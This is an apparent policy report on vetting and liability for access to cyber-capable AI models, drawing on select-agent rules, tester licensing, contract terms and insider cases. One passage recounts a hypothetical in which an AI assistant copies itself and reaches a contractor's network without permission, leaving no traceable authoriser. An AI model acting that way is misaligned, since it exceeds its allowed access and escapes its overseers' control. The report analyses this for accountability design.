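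In November the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted remote use of advanced chips. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), overseas data centers have to investigate who owns their customers. They may also need a license if, after the chips arrive, they start selling significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The same rule removed the control-list entry for AI model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

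An exporter of machines has to make most of its judgments before the goods leave, but an AI developer can limit an organization to a few users and a narrow task at first, watch what they do, and widen or end the access later. The developer can therefore approve some customers on weaker evidence than an exporter would need.

This advantage does not apply to what the model has already produced. Once a user has copied a working exploit, the developer cannot recall it, just as an exporter cannot recall a shipped tool. Monitoring is also harder when a customer is exempt from data retention. Export-style rules would make more sense for those customers. They would undergo a fuller review beforehand and be required to keep logs for several years, which outside auditors would check.

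An AI developer can also give a customer a stronger hosted model without a new approval, whereas a validated end user may receive only the items on its list. OpenAI avoids this problem by requiring separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber.

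## Requiring both: select-agent rules and licensed security testing

In the United States, a scientist who wants to study the Ebola virus needs government approval, and so does the laboratory. Ebola is on the government's list of select agents, the pathogens and toxins it considers a severe threat to people, animals or crops. The list also includes anthrax, plague, ricin and foot-and-mouth disease. For the most dangerous agents, the employer must also judge whether the scientist is trustworthy, which a security clearance does not require, and either the employer or the government can deny the scientist access.

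*Bridging Science and Security for Biological Research* (Berger, Wolinetz and colleagues, 2013) traces the rules to Larry Wayne Harris, a white supremacist in Ohio who ordered plague bacteria from a culture collection under false pretenses in the 1990s. No law then stopped someone like him from getting dangerous pathogens. He was convicted of wire fraud and received probation. The first rules, in 1997, were meant to record where select agents were and who had access to them. Congress added a background check on each person with access after the 2001 attacks. Assessments by employers followed in 2012, after the FBI traced the anthrax letters to a scientist with approved access.

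### From registration to inspection

The organization applies first, to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Department of Agriculture (USDA), which jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program. The application lists the agents the organization wants, the people who will have access, the work they will do and the rooms they will use. Officials inspect the site before they issue a certificate.

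Under the eCFR's *§ 73.7 Registration and related security risk assessments*, a certificate covers one physical location, specific agents and specific activities, for at most three years. A laboratory approved to test plague samples therefore can't start breeding drug-resistant plague in the same room. It would first need an amendment, and probably separate permission, because the program treats some experiments of that kind as restricted. A certificate is much narrower than approval for an AI cyber tier.

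The rules also let an individual register without an employer. That person would still need a laboratory that passed inspection, which would rule out nearly everyone. The AI developers' published routes into restricted biology are stricter about applicants without an employer.

Each organization must appoint a government-approved Responsible Official. This person must have the authority to act for the organization and be physically present at the site, not just available by phone. The official has every registered space inspected each year, investigates certain safety failures, and tells the government when someone loses access. An organization that loses its official can keep working with select agents only if it appoints another approved person.

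The FBI then runs a security risk assessment on everyone who will have access. Despite the name, this is an electronic records check, far less than the investigation behind a security clearance. It looks for people in categories that Congress has barred, including:

- people convicted of, or under indictment for, a crime punishable by more than a year in prison;
- unlawful drug users and fugitives;
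- people in the country illegally;
- people whom a court has committed to a mental institution;
- members of terrorist organizations, and most nationals of countries that the US government lists as sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent residents.

The government must refuse anyone in these categories. Under the eCFR's *§ 73.10 Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments*, it may also refuse anyone whom a law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of terrorism or of being a foreign agent. Approval lasts up to three years, and people can appeal a refusal.

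The laboratory can still refuse access to an approved person. *Know Your Scientist* calls the program a hybrid because the government decides who is barred and the institution controls access day to day. Program inspectors visit, sometimes unannounced, to check whether the institution is following the rules.

The main safeguards act on different levels:

| Safeguard | Acts on | Who carries it out |
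|---|---|---|
| Registration for a place, agents and activities | Organization | CDC or USDA |
| Records check on owners and senior managers | People who control the organization | FBI, with an exemption for public bodies |
| Responsible Official | Organization, through one named person | Organization appoints, government approves |
| Security risk assessment | Each person with access | FBI |
| Suitability assessment, for the most dangerous agents | Each person with access | Employer |
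| Inspections | Organization | CDC or USDA, plus the organization's own each year |

### The employer's assessment

The Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012) created the Tier 1 category for the agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and the most potential for mass casualties or other devastating effects. Tier 1 includes Ebola, anthrax, plague and smallpox. About half of all registered organizations work with at least one Tier 1 agent.

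The eCFR requires these organizations to assess each person's suitability before giving access and to keep monitoring it afterward. They must also have procedures for staff to report their own and their colleagues' problems, and must train staff in those procedures. Anyone with unescorted access to smallpox virus also needs a Top Secret government clearance.

Employers mostly decide what the assessment should contain. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* (2022) suggests looking at past addresses, jobs, degrees, criminal records and references, and perhaps interviewing the applicant. As with clearances, favorable evidence counts too. Nearly all of this is advice, so an employer could comply with a fairly minimal assessment, and two laboratories could reach opposite conclusions about the same scientist.

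Still, the employer can learn things that the FBI's check doesn't consider. A series of arrests for minor offenses has no effect on the federal result, but an employer may treat it as a sign of instability. A former supervisor can also tell the employer that someone ignored safety rules. After the scientist starts work, colleagues may notice unauthorized experiments at night, which staff should report under the guidance.

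It also encourages employers to let people step back from Tier 1 work temporarily, for instance during a long illness, without reporting this to the program. This seems sensible, because people are more likely to admit that they are struggling if doing so won't end their careers.

The government oversees these assessments less closely than it oversees the laboratory. Inspectors review the security plan and any assessment records, and they interview staff. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*, at a minimum they look for a formal description of the program and evidence that everyone involved has enrolled and received adequate training. An inspector can confirm all of that without learning whether the employer made good decisions. Scientists also have less protection here, because the rules don't require employers to offer an appeal.

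### The program in numbers

At the end of 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered organizations and 8,902 people with approved access, according to the September 2025 annual report, the newest listed in CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports*. Universities and other academic institutions made up 36% of the organizations, state and local government bodies 29%, companies 17%, federal bodies 13% and private nonprofits 5%.

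The program granted 4,210 approvals in 2024, including renewals, and barred 18 people, or roughly one for every 230 approvals. Seven of the 18 were in the country illegally, six had serious convictions, three used drugs unlawfully, one was under indictment and one fell under the mental health category. Four appealed, and all four lost. In each of the previous nine years, the program barred between 10 and 30 people.

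None of the 18 was barred for links to terrorism. The figures don't show whether people with such links rarely apply, perhaps because they expect the check to find them, or apply with clean records and get through. The federal check almost always ends in approval, which leaves most of the judging of individuals to employers. No comparable figures exist for how many people employers deny access to Tier 1 agents, so it is unclear whether the federal check or employers stop more people.

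The Federal Select Agent Program carried out 196 inspections in 2024. It did not suspend or revoke any registrations, though one organization entered a voluntary corrective plan and another faced referral for possible fines over its inventory and records. In 2025 the program issued 164 final inspection reports, 88% of them within its target of 30 business days. It tells organizations immediately when an inspection finds something that compromises safety or security.

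Laboratories reported nine losses in 2024 and no thefts. One laboratory later recovered the missing material, and the other eight losses were record-keeping errors, such as a sample used or destroyed without updating the inventory. The program also told the FBI about five other matters, including a trespasser and a suspected phishing e-mail.

Releases, which include spills, needle injuries and bites from infected animals, were far more common. Laboratories reported 273 of them, of which 231 exposed workers, but nobody fell ill. Of the 945 people who received medical checks or treatment, 876 worked outside the program, usually at hospitals or diagnostic laboratories that had handled a sample before knowing what was in it. Releases are therefore a poor measure of how well the program vets people.

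Figures on losses and thefts are more relevant, but they depend on laboratories noticing that something is missing. Because bacteria multiply, a scientist could take a little of a living culture without visibly changing the inventory. Participants at the 2013 meeting that Berger and colleagues describe similarly said that exact inventories aren't informative or feasible for pathogens that researchers are actively experimenting on.

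The program also reports that since 2003 no laboratory worker has died, and no member of the public has fallen ill, from work with select agents in regulated laboratories. This is a good safety record but weak evidence that the vetting works, because deliberate attacks by scientists are so rare that two decades without one would be fairly likely even if the checks did nothing.

### What the rules cost research

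Getting registered can take years. Of the 15 new applications the program had under review in 2024, 12 had arrived in earlier years, two of them as far back as 2019. The program approved seven, and applicants withdrew two. The number of registered organizations has generally declined since 2015, and 105 withdrew over the decade. Those that left in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents, perhaps because their research interests had changed or because they had decided the work was no longer worth the effort.

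The best quantitative evidence concerns the first round of background checks. In a 2010 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues compared published research on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws of 2001 and 2002, with *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that isn't a select agent, as a control. The number of papers and authors grew, and research didn't become concentrated in a few institutions. But authors left the field at a higher rate than *Klebsiella* researchers left theirs, and each paper took two to five times as much US funding as before.

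That probably overstates the burden of the rules. Federal biodefense funding rose sharply after the anthrax letters, and some of it paid for buildings, equipment and new researchers who would take years to publish. The study also predates the Tier 1 assessments.

Evidence on those assessments is mostly anecdotal. Berger and colleagues report on a meeting of scientists, administrators and officials in April 2013, just as the new requirements took effect. Participants said that unfamiliar suitability requirements and shrinking budgets had led staff to leave. Representatives of about five institutions said they had destroyed their samples of the SARS virus after it joined the list. Although the rules are partly about safety, biosafety officers had less time to train scientists in person because of the paperwork.

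Some of the burden was self-imposed. Several institutions put all their select-agent staff through the Tier 1 process because their buildings didn't separate the two kinds of work. Others adopted practices that the rules didn't require, such as non-disclosure agreements, because official guidance mentioned them. The meeting's participants had to comply with the rules, so they were likely to talk more about the burdens than the benefits. Still, a developer that publishes "suggestions" for its customers should expect some of them to treat those as requirements.

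The 2010 executive order that led to the Tier 1 rules, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, already cited concerns that the cost and complexity of compliance could discourage legitimate research. Tiering was partly a response to these concerns, since it confined the heaviest requirements to a short list of agents.

Expert bodies doubted that deeper checks on individuals would achieve much. In 2009 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended against a mandatory national personnel reliability program like those used for nuclear weapons, which include medical and psychological screening. It found too little evidence that such programs stop insider threats to justify the burden. A National Academies committee reached a similar conclusion that year and put more emphasis on a laboratory culture in which people look out for each other and report concerns.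 The 2012 rules went partway toward a mandatory program, requiring assessments but letting employers choose their content.

### Testers and their firms in Britain and Singapore

Computer security has no direct equivalent of the select-agent rules. Anyone can learn to write an exploit, and no government registers the places where people do it. But some governments and industry bodies approve the people and firms that test clients' systems by breaking into them.

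Britain's CHECK scheme comes closest to a hybrid. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, approves companies to test the systems of public bodies and critical infrastructure. It looks at each company's methods and the quality of its reports. Testers need approved qualifications and a security clearance, which covers criminal records, finances and the files of MI5, the domestic security service. A qualified team leader has to run each test. Testers can do CHECK work only through an approved company.

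CHECK therefore covers skill, employer and character, though its evidence about character comes from security clearance, which was designed to protect state secrets. The clearance process can reveal debts or foreign ties, but it reveals much less about whether a tester will be tempted to look around a client's network after finding an unexpected way in.

CREST, a nonprofit industry body that started in Britain and now works internationally, accredits firms and separately certifies individual testers. It accredits firms after examining their procedures, including those for testing, data protection and personnel security. It certifies testers through technical exams. Passing is good evidence that someone can break into a network, but no evidence about whether they would do so without permission. Testers keep their certificates when they change employers, while the accreditation stays with the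 firm. Both firms and certified testers agree to codes of conduct, so CREST can act on complaints, but it leaves background checks to the employer.

Since 2022, Singapore has required companies and freelancers who sell penetration testing there to have a license under its Cybersecurity Act. Unlicensed sellers can face up to S$50,000 in fines, two years in prison, or both. Companies that only test their own systems don't need a license.

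The regulator checks whether the applicant is "fit and proper", including whether they have convictions for fraud or dishonesty. For a freelancer, it assesses the person who will do the testing, but for a company it assesses the senior managers, and the employees who do the testing need no license of their own. An early version of the law would have licensed individual practitioners too, but the government dropped this after a public consultation.

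| Scheme | What the firm shows | What the tester shows | Who looks into the tester's character |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHECK | Sound methods and qualified staff | An approved qualification | Government, through a clearance |
| CREST | Sound procedures, including for staff security | A pass in a technical exam | Employer |
| Singapore's license | Fit and proper managers | Nothing, if employed by a license holder | Regulator for freelancers, employer for everyone else |

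Singapore's law handles freelancers better than the AI programs do, since people without an employer can be licensed under roughly the same requirements as a company's managers. But it isn't a true hybrid, because freelancers and companies each pass only one check, and nobody outside a company has to vet its testers.

License holders must also keep records of each job for at least three years, including the client, the date, the type of service and the name of the person who did it. These records cost little to keep, and investigators can use them to connect an attack on a client to a named tester even though the regulator never approved that tester.

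### Why two refusals can work better than one

A hybrid's main advantage is that each check can catch people the other misses. Nobody knows the real rates, but suppose the government's records check would stop 30% of the people who intend misuse, and the employer's assessment would stop 40%. If the checks fail independently, 42% (0.7 × 0.6) would get past both, so together the checks would stop 58%.

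Requiring both checks rejects more honest applicants than requiring either one alone. If each check independently rejects 2% of them by mistake, the two together reject almost 4%. A third or fourth check would reject still more, and each would probably stop fewer attackers than the one before.

The independence of the two checks matters most here. If the employer assumes that anyone the FBI has approved must be safe, its own assessment becomes a formality, and the combined system stops only the 30% that the government would have stopped anyway. The combined system could even do worse than a single check if officials keep the federal check light because they expect employers to do the rest.

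The select-agent program somewhat reduces the risk that both checks wrongly approve the same person, because each uses different information. The FBI has records that a university can't search, and the university has references and daily contact. But under any rules, both checks will still wrongly approve some people. A careful person with no record, good references and a genuine research project will probably pass both.

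The program also lets a laboratory that hosts a visiting trainee accept the checks of the trainee's home institution. Even if the home institution has no formal suitability program, the guidance allows the host to count similar checks on references, employment and criminal history. The host must document this, and it can refuse a trainee whose status it can't confirm. Accepting another institution's checks is reasonable for a short, supervised visit. But if a host did so for a longer stay, and the home institution had itself relied on an earlier employer, years might have passed since anyone looked closely at the person.

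Employers' reluctance to reject skilled staff is a problem here too. Participants at the 2013 meeting worried that scientists on suitability committees might approve a newcomer because their own research depended on the newcomer's work.

The Responsible Official is supposed to connect the two levels. Regulators have one person to call, staff have one person to report to, and the organization can't easily claim that nobody was in charge. But the official is an employee whose managers may prefer not to hear about problems. In a webinar for these officials, the Federal Select Agent Program (2021) said that they need support from upper management, and its examples of inspection findings included an official who wasn't familiar with the regulations. A weak official hurts both levels, because much of what the government knows about a laboratory between inspections comes through that person.

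### When someone leaves

A hybrid system also makes access easier to end. A scientist can use a select-agent approval only at a registered organization, so resigning ends their access to the agents. The Responsible Official must immediately tell the government that the scientist's access has ended and why. If the postdoctoral virologist from the earlier example moved to a new university to work on Ebola, that university would have to be registered for the virus, add the virologist to its registration and do its own suitability assessment.

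Scientists can work at a second registered organization without another federal check by asking their Responsible Official to have the government share their approved status with it for a set period. If the first organization ends a scientist's access, its official must immediately tell the official at the second. At the end of 2024, the 8,902 approved people held 9,225 access approvals in total.

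Most AI programs have the first half of this arrangement, because an employer can close a departing user's account. The second half, reporting the reason, would be more useful to a developer than to the government, because a tester can join another firm's approved red team within days. If one firm dismissed a tester for attacking systems without permission and another gave the tester access again, Anthropic might never learn of the dismissal unless the first firm chose to report it. Firms may be reluctant to do so, since a former employee could sue over a false accusation and the report might draw attention to the firm's own supervision. The select-agent rules address this by making the report a legal duty, while a developer could only require it by contract.

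## Who answers for misuse

A developer can close an abusive account within minutes, but the victim of an attack will want more than that. Four conditions have to hold before anyone fully answers for misuse:

1. Investigators can trace the act to a user.
2. Somebody had a duty to prevent it.
3. A court, a regulator or the developer can impose a sanction on that party.
4. The victim can get compensation.

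If any of these fails, there is an accountability gap. Individuals and organizations tend to fail in different places.

| Condition | Verified individual | Approved organization |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing | Strong, with one checked person per account | Strong for the company, weaker for the employee |
| Duty | Falls on the user alone | Falls on the user and on an employer who can supervise |
| Sanction | Loss of access, lawsuits, prison | Loss of access, lawsuits and fines for the company; dismissal or prison for the employee |
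| Compensation | Limited to what one person owns | Depends on the company's wealth and on whether the law makes it pay |

Tracing misuse is harder than it looks in the table, because a victim sees only the attack. A hospital that loses its records cannot tell that a model helped, let alone which account to ask about. Tracing the attack requires matching it to a stored prompt, which only the developer or a customer with its own logs can do.

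The threat of losing access can deter even a user with no savings. A bug hunter who earns $150,000 a year with a model's help has a lot to lose by being banned. But the threat works only on people who want to keep using the model, and someone planning a single large theft may not care.

### What one person can pay

In a 1986 article, *The Judgment Proof Problem*, the economist Steven Shavell analyzed people who cannot pay for the harm they cause. Someone with $100,000 who causes $50 million of harm can pay for at most 0.2% of it. The victims bear the rest, so the person has too little financial reason to be careful.

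Suppose a tester could spend $20,000 on an isolated network that cuts the chance of a $50 million accident from 1% to 0.5%. The network prevents $250,000 of expected harm, so it is worth buying. But if the tester has only $100,000 to lose, their own expected loss falls by just $500 (0.5% × $100,000). A tester who thinks only about money therefore won't buy the network, while a company with $50 million would.

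A small company might not take the precaution, because with $2 million in assets it would spend $20,000 to save an expected $10,000. In this example, the precaution pays for itself only if a company has more than $4 million in assets, and many small testing firms have less. Their owners are usually not personally liable for the company's debts. So granting licenses to organizations solves the judgment-proof problem only when the organizations have enough assets.

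Shavell also pointed out that such people have little reason to buy liability insurance, because much of it would cover harm they could never have paid for themselves. A developer could make insurance a condition of access. This would help with accidents, but insurers generally refuse to cover harm that a policyholder causes on purpose.

Prison is the main deterrent against deliberate attacks by people with few assets. It works only if investigators can find the attacker and a country is willing to prosecute, so reliable identity checks matter even more for individuals than for wealthy companies.

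### When an employer has to pay

In the United States and Britain, an employer generally has to pay for harm that employees wrongfully cause in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. This rule, known as vicarious liability, gives the victim a richer party to sue.

An employer's vicarious liability is limited when employees act outside their job. If a tester mistypes an address and takes down a stranger's server, the security firm will probably have to pay, because the tester was trying to do the firm's work. If the same tester uses the firm's access at night to empty an ex-partner's bank account, the firm will probably not be vicariously liable. In 2020 Britain's Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not vicariously liable for an auditor with a grudge who had published the payroll data of almost 100,000 colleagues.

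A victim can still argue that the employer itself was negligent, for instance because it gave access to someone with a known history of break-ins, but most of the evidence is in the employer's files. Employer liability therefore works best for accidents and overzealous testing, and worst for an insider who acts for private reasons.

The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman analyzed a broader kind of responsibility in *Gatekeepers* (1986). A gatekeeper can prevent misconduct by refusing to cooperate, as an auditor does by not signing false accounts. Gatekeeper liability penalizes someone who cooperates when they should have refused, even if they don't employ the wrongdoer.

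Kraakman argued that holding a gatekeeper liable for someone else's misconduct makes sense only if ordinary penalties fail to deter the wrongdoer and the gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to refuse to help. Refusing must also reliably stop the misconduct, and the gatekeeper must be able to detect it at a reasonable cost.

A university that sponsors an outside virologist is a gatekeeper in this sense. It can easily confirm that the virologist and the project are real, so it is reasonable to penalize it for vouching carelessly. But it usually can't see the virologist's conversations with the model, and holding it liable for everything the virologist types would mostly lead it to refuse sponsorship. Refusing also does little to prevent misuse if the virologist can download a similar model.

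### Why an organization might hide what it finds

Punishing organizations can backfire. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) explains that a company that monitors its employees deters some wrongdoing but also uncovers more of what remains. If the company is punished for everything it uncovers, it may prefer not to monitor them.

Suppose a security firm would lose $5 million if a developer removed it from an access program. Each year there is a 2% chance that one of its testers misuses the model, and the developer notices one case in 10. The firm's expected loss is $10,000 a year (2% × 10% × $5 million).

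The firm then starts to review its testers' sessions. This deters some misuse, halving the yearly chance of it to 1%. But the firm now finds and reports every case, so its expected loss rises to $50,000 (1% × $5 million), plus the cost of the reviews.

It could also continue the reviews but not report what they find. Once it has found a case, reporting it costs $5 million, while staying silent costs $500,000 on average because the developer will probably never notice.

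The usual answer is to reduce the penalty for firms that report themselves. In this example, the firm would report if the resulting penalty, perhaps a short suspension of the team involved, cost it less than $500,000. Arlen and Kraakman favored heavy penalties for companies that fail to monitor or report and much lighter ones for those that do. US export officials also reduce penalties for companies that disclose their own violations.

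Better monitoring by the developer would also help. If the developer noticed half of all cases, a firm that stayed silent would lose $2.5 million on average, so it would be willing to come forward even if doing so carried a heavier sanction. Customers whose prompts the developer doesn't keep have the most to gain from staying silent.

The same problem affects the proposal in *Know Your Scientist* to remove a whole institution after repeated failures. The threat would make senior managers take the program seriously. But if 200 researchers at a university could lose access because of one colleague, anyone who noticed something odd would have a strong reason not to report it.

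A developer could remove the user at once and restrict the team while the institution investigates. It could remove the whole institution only if managers took part, hid the misuse or ignored earlier warnings. The leniency an institution earns by reporting misuse would have to shrink with each repeat. Otherwise, an institution with poor controls could report the same failure every few months and keep its access.

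### OpenAI's contract with organizations

OpenAI attached its contract for organizations, in English, even to *Prašyti patikimos prieigos kibernetiniam saugumui*, the Lithuanian version of its cyber application form. The contract makes the customer responsible for "all activities that occur using the Approved Access Credentials", with no exception for employees who act outside their job. A tester who uses the credentials to rob an ex-partner at night would put the firm in breach, even if a court held that the robbery had nothing to do with the tester's work. The wording also seems to cover anyone who steals the credentials and uses them.

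The customer must notify OpenAI immediately if it knows or reasonably suspects that someone has gained unauthorized access or that an approved employee has used the model for an unapproved purpose. It must also report material changes to what it said in its application, and failing to report them counts as a material breach.

The contract doesn't promise leniency to customers who make these reports. OpenAI may take any action it considers necessary, including suspending the customer without a refund. It may instead ask for more documents or add conditions, but a company deciding whether to report a rogue tester can't count on that. Anthropic likewise reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access to its cyber program at its sole discretion. Either developer could encourage reporting by publishing how it will treat customers who come forward.

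If a customer breaches the terms, it must pay what OpenAI owes to third parties as a result, including reasonable legal fees. This indemnity has no cap.

Making a tester's employer reimburse OpenAI for misuse claims, even without a limit, protects OpenAI more than it protects victims. Suppose an approved tester wrecks a hospital's network and causes $50 million of damage. If the hospital sues OpenAI and wins, the employer has to reimburse OpenAI. If the hospital can't show that OpenAI was legally at fault, OpenAI owes it nothing and the employer has no damages to reimburse. The hospital then has to sue the tester, who can't pay, or the employer, which can argue that the attack was outside the tester's job, so the hospital could end up with nothing.

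OpenAI could require customers to accept direct liability to victims. That would close much of the gap for wealthy customers, though many would probably refuse to sign.

Government bodies are exempt from the indemnity if the law prohibits them from agreeing to it. US federal agencies, for example, generally can't promise to cover open-ended costs that Congress hasn't funded. The exemption applies only to government bodies, so a private contractor that signs up to do government work apparently still owes the indemnity. Exempt bodies remain responsible for activity under their credentials, and OpenAI can still suspend them.

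### Individuals and Anthropic's customers

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) apply to individuals outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* apply to its business customers. The table compares both with OpenAI's cyber contract.

| | OpenAI cyber customer (organization) | OpenAI individual | Anthropic business customer |
|---|---|---|---|
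| Responsible for | All activity using the approved credentials | All activity under the account | All activity under the account |
| Must report | Suspected break-ins and misuse, immediately | No stated duty | A compromised account or an attack on it, promptly |
| Must cover third-party claims against the developer | Yes, if the use broke the program's terms | No | Yes, if the use broke Anthropic's policies, except to the extent that Anthropic was at fault |
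| Limit on that payment | None | Does not apply | None |

An individual bug hunter owes OpenAI no indemnity under its general terms, which require one only from businesses and organizations. Victims can still sue the bug hunter under ordinary law. OpenAI limits its own liability to the user to $100 or what the user paid for the service in the past 12 months, whichever is greater, but that limit doesn't bind a victim who never agreed to the terms.

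Anthropic's business customers take on less liability than organizations in OpenAI's cyber program. A customer doesn't have to indemnify Anthropic to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's own misconduct or breach of contract. OpenAI's cyber contract has no such exclusion. Anthropic's terms also limit most other liability to the past year's fees. Suppose a customer paid $200,000 in fees over the past year and its breach cost the developer $3 million in investigations. Anthropic could recover at most $200,000, while OpenAI could seek the full $3 million.

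The difference in reporting duties matters more for catching insiders. Anthropic's commercial terms require customers to report a compromised account, but they don't clearly require a bank to report that it caught its own approved tester misusing the model. Anthropic can request information to check compliance, but it has to know there is something to ask about. Customers in its cyber program also accept separate terms, which may be stricter.

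Anthropic seems to demand more from individuals than OpenAI does. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, quotes an Anthropic clause in which users promise to cover "any and all liabilities" arising from their breach. Anthropic's consumer terms govern its personal plans, while anyone using an API key comes under the commercial terms, which include an indemnity. The difference between the two developers is probably small in practice, since someone with $100,000 can pay only about that much, even if they promised to cover unlimited liabilities.

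### Contractors, clients and shared accounts

It hardly matters to OpenAI whether a freelancer counts as a customer's own personnel under the cyber contract, because the customer is responsible for the freelancer's activity either way. If the freelancer doesn't count, the customer has also broken the contract by sharing its credentials.

The distinction between an employee and a freelancer matters more to a victim. Courts in the United States and Britain generally don't make a company pay for wrongs committed by an independent contractor, with exceptions such as especially dangerous work. A freelancer's victim might therefore have no claim against the company unless the company was itself careless. Anthropic avoids some of this uncertainty by making outside testing firms apply for themselves, but the uncertainty remains for freelancers who have no firm.

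OpenAI's rule on explicit permission seems to let a penetration-testing firm test its clients' systems, but OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* excludes "externally offered security services" from permitted internal use. A firm that relied on the first rule might discover after an accident that OpenAI considered the whole job a breach. The firm would then owe the uncapped indemnity for work its client had authorized. OpenAI should clarify in writing whether firms may do client work. Until it does, a careful firm would ask before its first client job.

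Even with clear rules, a client's permission protects the tester only for the work it covers. A test of one company's website can spread to the systems of a hosting provider that never agreed to it. The testing firm's contract may limit its liability to the client, but it can't limit its liability to the hosting provider, which never signed it.

Shared service accounts make it harder to trace misuse to a person. OpenAI's 2025 services agreement and its 2026 agreement for US government buyers allow only one person to use each end-user account. But in the cyber program, OpenAI lets "approved users or services" use an API project's key. If a scanning tool runs every night with that key, OpenAI's logs may identify the project but not the employee who changed the tool's instructions.

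Anthropic recommends replacing API keys with Workload Identity Federation, in which software proves its identity and receives a short-lived credential. This makes a stolen credential less useful and shows which software made a request. To find the person responsible, the customer still has to record who started or changed each job. In its onboarding guide, OpenAI tells customers to name the person who will run their first workflow and the person who will review it. A developer could require both names for every automated job, which would be very little work for customers.

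### Agents acting under a person's credential

An AI agent can plan and carry out a task with little human involvement. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, make users responsible for what agents do on their behalf. The terms also require users to set limits and provide oversight suited to the task and its possible consequences.

This gives somebody a duty, but the other conditions may still not be met. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical person who lets an AI assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant creates 17 copies of itself and consults other companies' agents, and the home network ends up using a defense contractor's network without permission. By the time the FBI arrives, some of the agents have shut down, and nobody can establish which one authorized the connection.

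Arbel and colleagues use the term "thin" identification for tying each AI action to a human, and they compare it with the customer checks that banks perform. Trusted-access programs already do part of this, because the first request comes from an approved account. The link between the action and the human can break when the agent passes work to another company's system.

Suppose the lone bug hunter tells an agent to test one company, and the agent follows a connection and breaks into another. The developer can trace the requests to the bug hunter, but prosecutors may struggle to show intent, which US law on computer break-ins generally requires, so the threat of prison is much weaker. The second company can sue for negligence, but it can recover no more than the bug hunter owns. Agents therefore weaken the main deterrent for individuals who can't pay damages, while a wealthy employer still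 has money to lose.

Arbel and colleagues argue that tying actions to people is not enough, because they expect agents to pursue their own goals, which users don't fully control. They propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property and be sued, and each of its official actions would need a digital certificate traceable to the owners. Like any other shell company, an A-corp with little money couldn't pay damages, unless the law also required it to hold assets or insurance.

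Access programs could use the certificates without creating a new kind of company. An approved user's agent could carry a credential that names the user, the task and the permitted targets, and any agent it delegated to would have to carry the same limits. Systems that ignored the credential would still be a problem, but investigators could at least see where in the chain of agents it stopped being followed.

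### The developer's own share

The developer chooses whom to approve, relaxes the safeguards, and can often see the prompts. It also probably has more money than most of its customers. In Kraakman's terms, it is an obvious gatekeeper, but it has a commercial interest in granting access.

It is unclear what a developer owes to victims when someone misuses its model. Under US law, someone who lends a car to a driver they know to be dangerous can be liable for the crash. A victim could argue by analogy that a developer was negligent to give an exploit-writing model to an applicant with obvious warning signs, or to ignore prompts that showed an attack in progress. It is unsettled how far courts will accept that argument, and it would be weaker against a developer that checked the applicant carefully and was deceived.

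Indemnities also affect which customers a developer wants. An approved bank that causes harm can reimburse the developer, whereas the developer may have to bear the cost itself if a bug hunter causes harm. Greater liability for developers would encourage better vetting, but it would also give them a reason to turn away even trustworthy individuals and small firms. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has given this as a reason for keeping individuals out of its higher tiers.

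The argument about concealment applies to developers too. Stored prompts help investigators trace an attack, but they can also prove that the developer missed a warning. A law that made developers pay for every misuse they recorded would give them a reason to record less. Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring developers to keep the records and reducing the penalties for developers that report misuse promptly.

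## Insiders and impostors

Penalties only work after somebody notices the misuse, and in several well-documented cases that took years. Insiders misuse access they were properly granted, while impostors get access by posing as a person or business that deserves it. Few public cases involve AI, because trusted-access programs have existed only since February 2026. But the older cases involve the kinds of people these programs approve, such as a microbiologist, the head of an exploit company and professional incident responders.

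### Bruce Ivins and the anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to news organizations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The Justice Department closed the case in 2010, concluding that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's infectious-disease laboratory in Maryland, had acted alone. Ivins had died by suicide in 2008 while prosecutors were preparing charges, so no court tested the evidence.

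Some of that evidence was genetic. Spores from the letters shared rare mutations with a flask of anthrax in Ivins's care. A National Academies committee reported in 2011 that the match was consistent with the flask being the source but didn't prove it, and that the science alone couldn't settle where the spores came from. The department had also relied on evidence such as Ivins's unusually long nights in the laboratory before the mailings. Several of Ivins's former colleagues remained unconvinced.

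A panel of psychiatrists and other specialists reviewed Ivins's medical records with a court's permission. Its 2011 report accepted the department's conclusion and criticized the Army. The panel found that Ivins had a long history of serious psychological problems that should have kept him from getting a security clearance, and that the Army could have learned much of this if anyone had followed up. The panel was judging in hindsight, which makes warnings look clearer than they were. Most people with a psychiatric history are not dangerous, and a rule excluding them all would mainly lead scientists to avoid treatment.

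If the department was right about Ivins, a records check on the individual would probably have missed him. He kept his laboratory access until late 2007, years after Congress introduced the FBI check for people who work with select agents, so he presumably passed it. His employer had more information about him, and an assessment like the one the select-agent rules now require for anthrax might have identified the risk if someone at the laboratory had been willing to follow up on uncomfortable answers from a respected colleague.

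### Peter Williams and the stolen exploits

Peter Williams ran Trenchant, a subsidiary of the defense contractor L3Harris that sells hacking tools to the US government and selected allies. In October 2025 he pleaded guilty to two counts of theft of trade secrets. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* describes how he stole eight exploit components over three years and sold them to a Russian broker that openly advertises the Russian government as a customer. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison. Zero Day reported that he must also pay $11.3 million in restitution, about a third of the $35 million he admitted the thefts had cost his employer.

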